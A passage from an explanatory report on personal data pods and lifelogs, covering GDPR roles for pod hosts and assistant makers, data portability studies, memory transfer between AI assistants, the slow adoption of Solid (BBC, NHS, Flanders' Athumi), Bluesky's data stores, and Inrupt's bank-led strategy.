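| That company keeps the prompt to train its own models | The model company | The model company, as controller |
| Ines opens the photo folder to the whole web | Ines | Ines, as controller |

The host's role is the hardest to classify. A processor acts for a controller, but if Ines is exempt, the host has no controller to act for. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities, but the preamble doesn't settle which role they have. The role determines whom the host must tell about a break-in. A controller normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor only has to tell its controller, so a host that counted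 as a processor would tell Ines, who would have no legal duty to tell Marta. It is safer to treat a host as a controller for anything it decides itself, such as security, backups and access logs.

If Ines ran the pod on a computer at home, there would be no host to hold responsible after a break-in.

A pod host might also count as a "data intermediary", a company that arranges data sharing between people and businesses. Current EU law requires intermediaries to register with the authorities and run the service through a separate legal entity. The June draft would make the scheme voluntary and replace the separate entity with a "functional separation". The argument for this is that the rules have made it hard for intermediaries to find a workable business model. But if a bank hosted Ines's pod, a separate company would protect her sleep data from the mortgage department better than a separate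 team would.

Agents make it harder to decide who set the purpose. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that systems which pursue open-ended goals and create their own workflows fit poorly with laws that assume people consent to known purposes. Ines's purpose is clear if she says "find a restaurant for my birthday", but if she says "deal with my inbox" and the assistant compares her insurance, it is hard to say she chose that purpose. The maker designed a system that makes such choices, which is a good reason to hold the maker responsible for them.

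Marta can still use her rights against the assistant's maker, since the household exemption protects only Ines. But she would first have to know which assistant Ines uses. The maker might also hold Marta's data only in Ines's account, under "my sister", and would have to confirm that Marta was that sister without revealing anything about Ines.

### What people get when they ask

Tests of data portability show that many companies respond to requests, but often with files that are hard to use. For *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*, Wong and Henderson (2019) sent 230 requests to a wide range of companies. Companies returned files in many formats, some of which did not meet the GDPR's requirements, and some companies confused portability with other rights.

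For *Data Portability Between Online Services* (2021), Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues tested whether someone could export data from one online service and import it into another. They examined 182 services, including the hundred most visited websites in the EU. Surprisingly, the most popular services exported more data than smaller ones and accepted more imports. Exports posed little threat to a dominant company because there was no working way to transfer data directly between services. Both studies predate the Digital Markets Act's portability duty, so the largest platforms may do better now.

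A JSON file can meet the GDPR's standard and still be of little use, because the law doesn't specify what the fields should be called. Direct transfers work best where companies have agreed on the details, as Apple and Google have for moving photo libraries between their services.

People can move memories between AI assistants more simply, because language models can read ordinary text. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced an experimental tool for importing memories into its assistant, Claude. The user asks their old assistant to write out everything it remembers about them, then pastes the answer into Claude, which saves the relevant facts. People can export Claude's memories in a similar way.

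This method can transfer inferences that the legal right to portability leaves out. If the old assistant lists "likes Thai food", the new one can save it. But a model writes the list, so it may omit things or get them wrong. The list also leaves out the sources, which makes mistakes harder to trace. It makes sense to read the list before pasting it, to correct mistakes and remove anything the new company doesn't need. People who want the originals can usually download their chats. ChatGPT's export, for example, includes a JSON file of conversations, which is more complete than a list of memories but much harder to go through.

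### Ines's five records

Suppose that on Monday 16 March 2026, two days after the dinner at Marta's, Ines decided to collect the five records herself. She could get most of the data, by different routes:

| Record | Best legal route | What she could get | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card receipt | EU payment law, through a licensed company, or the GDPR | Shop, amount and date | The dishes, which the bank never knew |
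| Watch reading | Data Act | Steps and times | Scores the maker calculates |
| Map visit | Digital Markets Act for a listed service such as Google Maps, otherwise the GDPR | Location points and times | The guess that she was at the wine bar |
| Photo | GDPR | The picture, with its time and coordinates | The software's match of Marta's face |
| Streamed film | GDPR | Title and viewing times | The service's profile of her tastes |

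Most of what might be missing is inferences. She could ask for those under the right of access, but the companies wouldn't have to send them in a format her software could read. If her map app stores location history only on the device, as some do, she would have to export it from her phone, because the company may not have a readable copy.

The bank, the watch and a listed map service could keep supplying new data if she authorised a suitable company to receive it. She would depend on exports for the photo and the film, which could take until 16 April and would cover only the period up to her request. Many services offer downloads much sooner than the legal deadline, but she would have to repeat them to keep the lifelog up to date.

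If an assistant had joined the records into "dinner with sister", she could ask its maker for a copy of that episode, have the mistake about the film corrected and, in many cases, have the whole episode deleted. She couldn't insist that the maker send it to a competitor. But her own software could rebuild the episode, including the mistake, from the five original records.

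## Why are data pods still little used?

A pod would be a convenient place for Ines to keep those five records, but very few people use one. Carvalho, who ran an early public Solid service for about two and a half years, estimated in October 2024 that it had 50,000 to 100,000 sign-ups but fewer than 100 daily users. Carvalho mostly blamed bugs, especially in the login system.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of users across all of Solid. In a March message to other developers, Pavlik (2026) wrote that a colleague who ran many pod services had mentioned "just a handful of active users". Pavlik had also created at least 20 test accounts on a single free service, so sign-up totals can be far higher than the number of users. Balseiro (2026) replied that developers would first have to agree on what an active user was.

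### Before Solid

Companies and universities had tried similar data stores before. Microsoft opened HealthVault in 2007 and Google opened Google Health in 2008. Both services let people gather their medical records in one place. Google closed its service at the start of 2012, saying it had not found a way to turn limited use into widespread adoption. Microsoft closed HealthVault in 2019.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built openPDS, which kept a person's phone data in a personal store and sent apps answers instead of raw records, but it remained a research project. Six British universities started the Hub of All Things in 2013 to give each person a small server of their own. A company later tried to build a business on it, but it never became widely used. The Digital Futures Commission's *Education Data Futures Essay 21* (2022) also lists Mydex, a data vault, and Databox, which processes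 data inside the store and releases only the results. According to the essay, Solid was mature enough that the Flemish government had started a project to give every citizen a store.

### The trials of 2020

Berners-Lee started Solid at MIT in the mid-2010s, and in November 2020 Inrupt launched a version for businesses. ITPro's *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee launches Solid privacy platform for enterprises* names the BBC, the National Health Service (NHS), NatWest bank and the Flemish government as early users. In *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee’s Solid data-privacy project enters the real world* (Meyer, 2020), Berners-Lee predicted that these projects would "kick off the network effect". People would get pods with useful data, developers would build apps for that data, and the apps would attract more people.

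The NHS project was meant to let patients keep medical data and health-app readings in a pod and share some of this data with doctors, relatives and carers. There is no sign that it became a regular service. Inrupt later used the past tense to describe its work with an unnamed British bank, presumably NatWest.

In 2021 the BBC built a prototype that collected people's viewing and listening data from services such as Netflix and Spotify. Research Live's *A private life* (2023) describes how the BBC tested the idea with interviews, a survey of 1,500 people and a live trial. Of those under 35, 68% were open to using a personal data store. People liked seeing their health and spending data in one place, but the media section, which mattered most to the BBC, did not appeal to them.

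The BBC's next attempt, in 2022, let friends watch its programmes together online. Inrupt's *The BBC shows its audience the future of personal data access* explains that each viewer's pod stored what they watched and with whom. The BBC couldn't see this unless the viewer shared it. Before starting, people saw a screen about the pod, and one of the screen's three buttons read "I don't understand Data Pods". The BBC's head of product told Research Live that many visitors came back, but neither account gives the number of users.

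A pod that holds data from only one app gives its owner little more than the app's own storage would. The network effect Berners-Lee predicted starts when a second app reads the data, and most of these trials ended before that happened.

### Flanders

The Flemish government made the largest promise. The Flemish parliament voted unanimously in December 2022 to create a public data company, which launched as Athumi in May 2023. Inrupt, which supplied the software, wrote that all Flemish citizens would be able to receive a pod as Athumi added more uses. According to Belga News Agency's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi*, people would get their pods through itsme, an identity app.

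The first use was narrow. Job applicants could share a certified digital diploma with the recruitment company Randstad, according to Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024). A similar service for proof of student status was still being planned at the end of 2023. Most people apply for jobs only occasionally, so a diploma gives them little reason to open a pod again.

At its launch, Athumi aimed to reach 5,000 companies and a million transactions by the end of the year, the trade magazine Computable reported. It beat the first target and came close to the second, with 5,332 companies and 913,000 transactions. But these totals covered four data platforms, including one that builders use to find buried cables and pipes, and they don't show how many citizens had a pod.

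By June 2026, Athumi had connected 13,396 organisations and handled more than 23 million transactions. *Sovereign Data Spaces* (2026), a presentation by Athumi's managers, does not give the number of pods and calls them "a powerful building block" but "not a silver bullet". Four months later, the Belgian newspaper De Tijd reported that Athumi had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions of euros, and that its losses were growing, according to the summary in Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026). "No vault" probably refers to the general vault promised to every citizen, because the diploma service went into use in 2023.

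Athumi's losses are consistent with its own estimate that its services bring €86.8 million in benefits for €18.5 million in costs, because the benefits go to the companies and public bodies that use the services. But these benefits are not evidence that citizens wanted pods.

The Flemish government's citizen app has had more success. Meyer described the service behind it, My Citizen Profile, as connected to Solid in 2020, and the app passed one million downloads in 2025. Digitaal Vlaanderen, the government's digital agency, partly credits the addition of service vouchers, which households use to pay for cleaning and other help. Downloads don't measure pod use, but they suggest that people will install an app for a task they already have.

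### Apps wait for users, and companies wait for a reason

Suppose the maker of Ines's restaurant app must spend €20,000 to support pods, and each extra customer would bring in €5 a year. The maker would need 40 years to recover the money if 100 pod users joined, but only about two weeks if 100,000 did. Each developer can sensibly wait, and while they all wait, Ines has no reason to get a pod.

A company with many customers could break the deadlock, but it would make it easier for them to leave. If its app has five years of Ines's restaurant visits, she may stay because a rival would know nothing about her. If the company put those visits in her pod, she could let a rival read them the same day. The company would be paying for a change that benefits newcomers. A newcomer would gladly support pods, but it has no history to put in them.

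This helps explain why so many early partners were public bodies. The BBC doesn't need to sell its viewers' data, so it could store their viewing records where it couldn't see them. A streaming company that relies on viewing records to keep subscribers would lose more by doing the same. The Solid panel's answer is that companies needn't give up their data. That removes the objection, but Ines loses much of the benefit if the company keeps its own copy and a rival still can't get one.

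### Agreeing on words

Agreeing on a shared vocabulary is slow even for mundane subjects. Athumi worked with a government standards team on a common description of cables and pipes. They also needed a cooperation agreement between Belgium's governments for the rest of the country to recognise it as a standard. Pipes have owners and measurable depths and diameters, so they are easier to define than meals and visits, and no authority can make the developers of lifelog apps agree on how to describe those.

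Solid's developers have also had trouble agreeing on permissions. In the message Pavlik was answering, the project's leader, Jesse Wright, asked developers which of Solid's two permission languages their software supported and why. Wright wanted the answers to help decide which specifications to recommend in 2026.

### Slow questions and lost passwords

A company with one database can answer a question about many people quickly. With pods, software has to query each person's server. Suppose Ines wants to find an evening when 40 friends can come to a party, and each friend's calendar is in a different pod. If each pod requires three exchanges of a tenth of a second each, querying them one after another takes 12 seconds. Querying them all at once is faster, but still takes as long as the slowest pod. If each pod has a 99% chance of replying within a second, the chance that all 40 do is 67%.

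Better software can reduce the delay. In 2023 Ruben Taelman and Ruben Verborgh of Ghent University reported that their methods for following links between simulated Solid pods found correct answers within seconds, which existing methods could not do. That is fast enough for planning a party but too slow for an app that has to refresh friends' posts every time someone opens it.

A lifelog in one pod avoids the problem of many servers, but it can still be slow to search. If each of the 79,000 episodes in a dense lifelog were a separate file and an assistant could read 20 files a second, reading them all would take more than an hour. The assistant would therefore build an index in advance. The index has to contain much of the information in the files, so if the assistant's maker keeps the index, much of Ines's data is also stored outside her pod.

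Pods also give people work that companies now do for them. Users have to choose a host, approve each app, notice when a permission is too broad and recover their account if they lose the password. Pavlik, an experienced developer, finds it faster to create a new test account than to find or recover the password for an old one. The free service Pavlik was using also accepted email addresses that didn't exist, which would make recovery by email impossible. Losing a test account doesn't matter, but someone who kept ten years of photos in a pod could lose them all.

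There is little good evidence on how well ordinary people manage these tasks. Carvalho's figures suggest that most people gave up early, but the software was buggy and many of the accounts may have been tests. The BBC's survey measured interest, and people who like the idea of controlling their data may not want to spend an evening doing it.

### What Bluesky shows

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has given personal data stores to far more people. By late 2025 it had about 40 million users. It runs on the AT Protocol, a set of open rules under which each account has its own store for its posts, likes and follows. A user can move the store to another host without losing followers, and other apps can read the store.

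Most Bluesky users joined for the social network and received a personal data store as part of it, often without knowing. The company also wrote the first shared vocabulary, for posts and follows, so developers could use that instead of waiting for a committee to write one. To avoid slow queries, Bluesky copies the public records from all the stores into a central index, which the app searches.

| | Bluesky's stores | A pod for a lifelog |
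|---|---|---|
| Why people get one | They join a social network | They have to want a pod, or get one from a company |
| What it mainly holds | Public posts, likes and follows | Private email, photos, health and payments |
| How apps search it | A central index of everybody's public records | Permission from each owner |
| Who hosts it | Bluesky, in most cases | A host that the user or a company chooses |
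| What happens if a password leaks | Someone can post as the user | Someone can read years of private records |

Bluesky's example shows that personal stores can work on a large scale when they come with an app that people want, and that other developers will build on them once there are enough users. But most people stayed with the host they were given, so it doesn't show that they want to choose one. It also doesn't show that they would manage permissions well, because anyone can read a public post. The central index that makes Bluesky fast would be unacceptable for Ines's sleep data. When Bluesky added direct messages in 2024, it kept them in a separate central system instead of the users' stores.

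Solid and the AT Protocol may still help each other. A developer who used to work on Solid now works on identity for the AT Protocol, according to the Solid panel's written answers, published by the EDM Association. The panel expects login to be the first thing the two projects have in common.

### Can assistants break the deadlock?

Someone at the July 2026 webinar pointed out that Solid had struggled with adoption for ten years and asked what had changed. The panel named W3C's work on a standard and the growth of generative AI. It acknowledged elsewhere that most hosted pods are still experimental.

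A W3C standard should help with some of the obstacles. A bank is more likely to buy software that follows a recognised standard, and developers will have fewer variants to support. But a standard alone can't create a user base, and the current draft of Linked Web Storage lacks the features that would help people change hosts.

One way AI could help is by making apps cheaper to build. The panel says this has already sped up work on open-source tools for Solid. If AI cut the cost of pod support in the restaurant app from €20,000 to €1,000, 100 users would repay it in two years instead of 40. Developers could then start with far fewer users.

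More broadly, the panel claims that an assistant can replace many apps. A conversational program can discuss almost anything and read almost any kind of data, so Ines wouldn't have to wait for separate apps for restaurants, sleep and travel. It could also recognize that one app's "meal" and another's "dinner event" mean the same thing, which would make shared vocabularies less important. Each conversation would add data to the pod, so it wouldn't stay empty.

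This is a good argument that assistants make personal data more useful, but a weaker argument for pods, because an assistant that can read any kind of data can also read it where it already is. Gemini gets Nora's hotel booking directly from Gmail, and OpenJarvis can do the same for someone who has no pod. To put her emails in a pod, Ines would need software that connects to her inbox and copies each new message, and that software could give the emails straight to the assistant.

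Pods have a better chance with data that no other service holds yet, such as an assistant's memory. If Ines used one assistant at home and another at work, both could read a single list of allergies from her pod. People can already copy memories between assistants as text, but later changes to one copy don't appear in the other. For a pod to solve this, both makers would have to support it, and a large maker benefits when its assistant has information that a rival's lacks. Small companies and open-source projects have more to gain, so they are more likely to support pods first, but most people use other assistants.

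### Selling pods through banks and shops

Inrupt sells its software to organisations that already have customers, rather than waiting for people to look for pods. Banks, telecom companies and retailers would buy what it calls Enterprise Wallet Infrastructure, and their customers would get a data vault with Inrupt's assistant, Charlie, working on top of it.

The plan copies what worked for Bluesky, which was giving people the store along with a service. If a bank with two million customers offered Charlie and 1% of them used it each day, that would be 20,000 people, at least 200 times as many as on Carvalho's server. The bank would pay for the hosting, and its staff could help customers who lost their passwords.

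Inrupt tells companies it can help them keep their customers, a reason to buy that has little to do with privacy. If people ask ChatGPT which bank account to open, the answer may influence them more than a bank's brand or branches. Inrupt's chief executive, John Bruce, warned in London in June 2026 that companies would "all be disintermediated", with an AI company coming between them and their customers. A bank that supplied the assistant itself could keep that relationship. This motive is stronger than goodwill, and it may win over companies that ignored earlier appeals to give people control of their data.

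It also creates a conflict between the company and its customer. Inrupt says the value of a personal assistant should go back to the company the customer chose, but Ines might want Charlie to tell her that another bank has a cheaper mortgage. If her bank, phone company and supermarket each gave her a vault, she would also have three to look after, as Fenwick and colleagues feared. She could combine them only if all three companies let her use a single vault, and each would prefer to be the one providing it.

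Inrupt has described its product as further along than it is. In January, Inrupt (2026) wrote in an account of a conference the previous November that Charlie was "here now", but it was still not available in June. Inrupt also wrote that leading organisations in finance, retail, telecoms and government were already putting its approach into practice, but it named none of them. The one company it did name, Visa, had made an announcement about personalised shopping, which is not the same as giving people pods.

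Even if the software is ready, customers have to prefer it to what they already use. ChatGPT and Gemini each have more than a billion users and can add features without a bank's approval. Bruce told the November audience that companies had about three years before they lost the chance to keep their customers. A large bank could easily spend much of that time on security checks, contracts and a pilot, while its customers connected their inboxes to another company's assistant.
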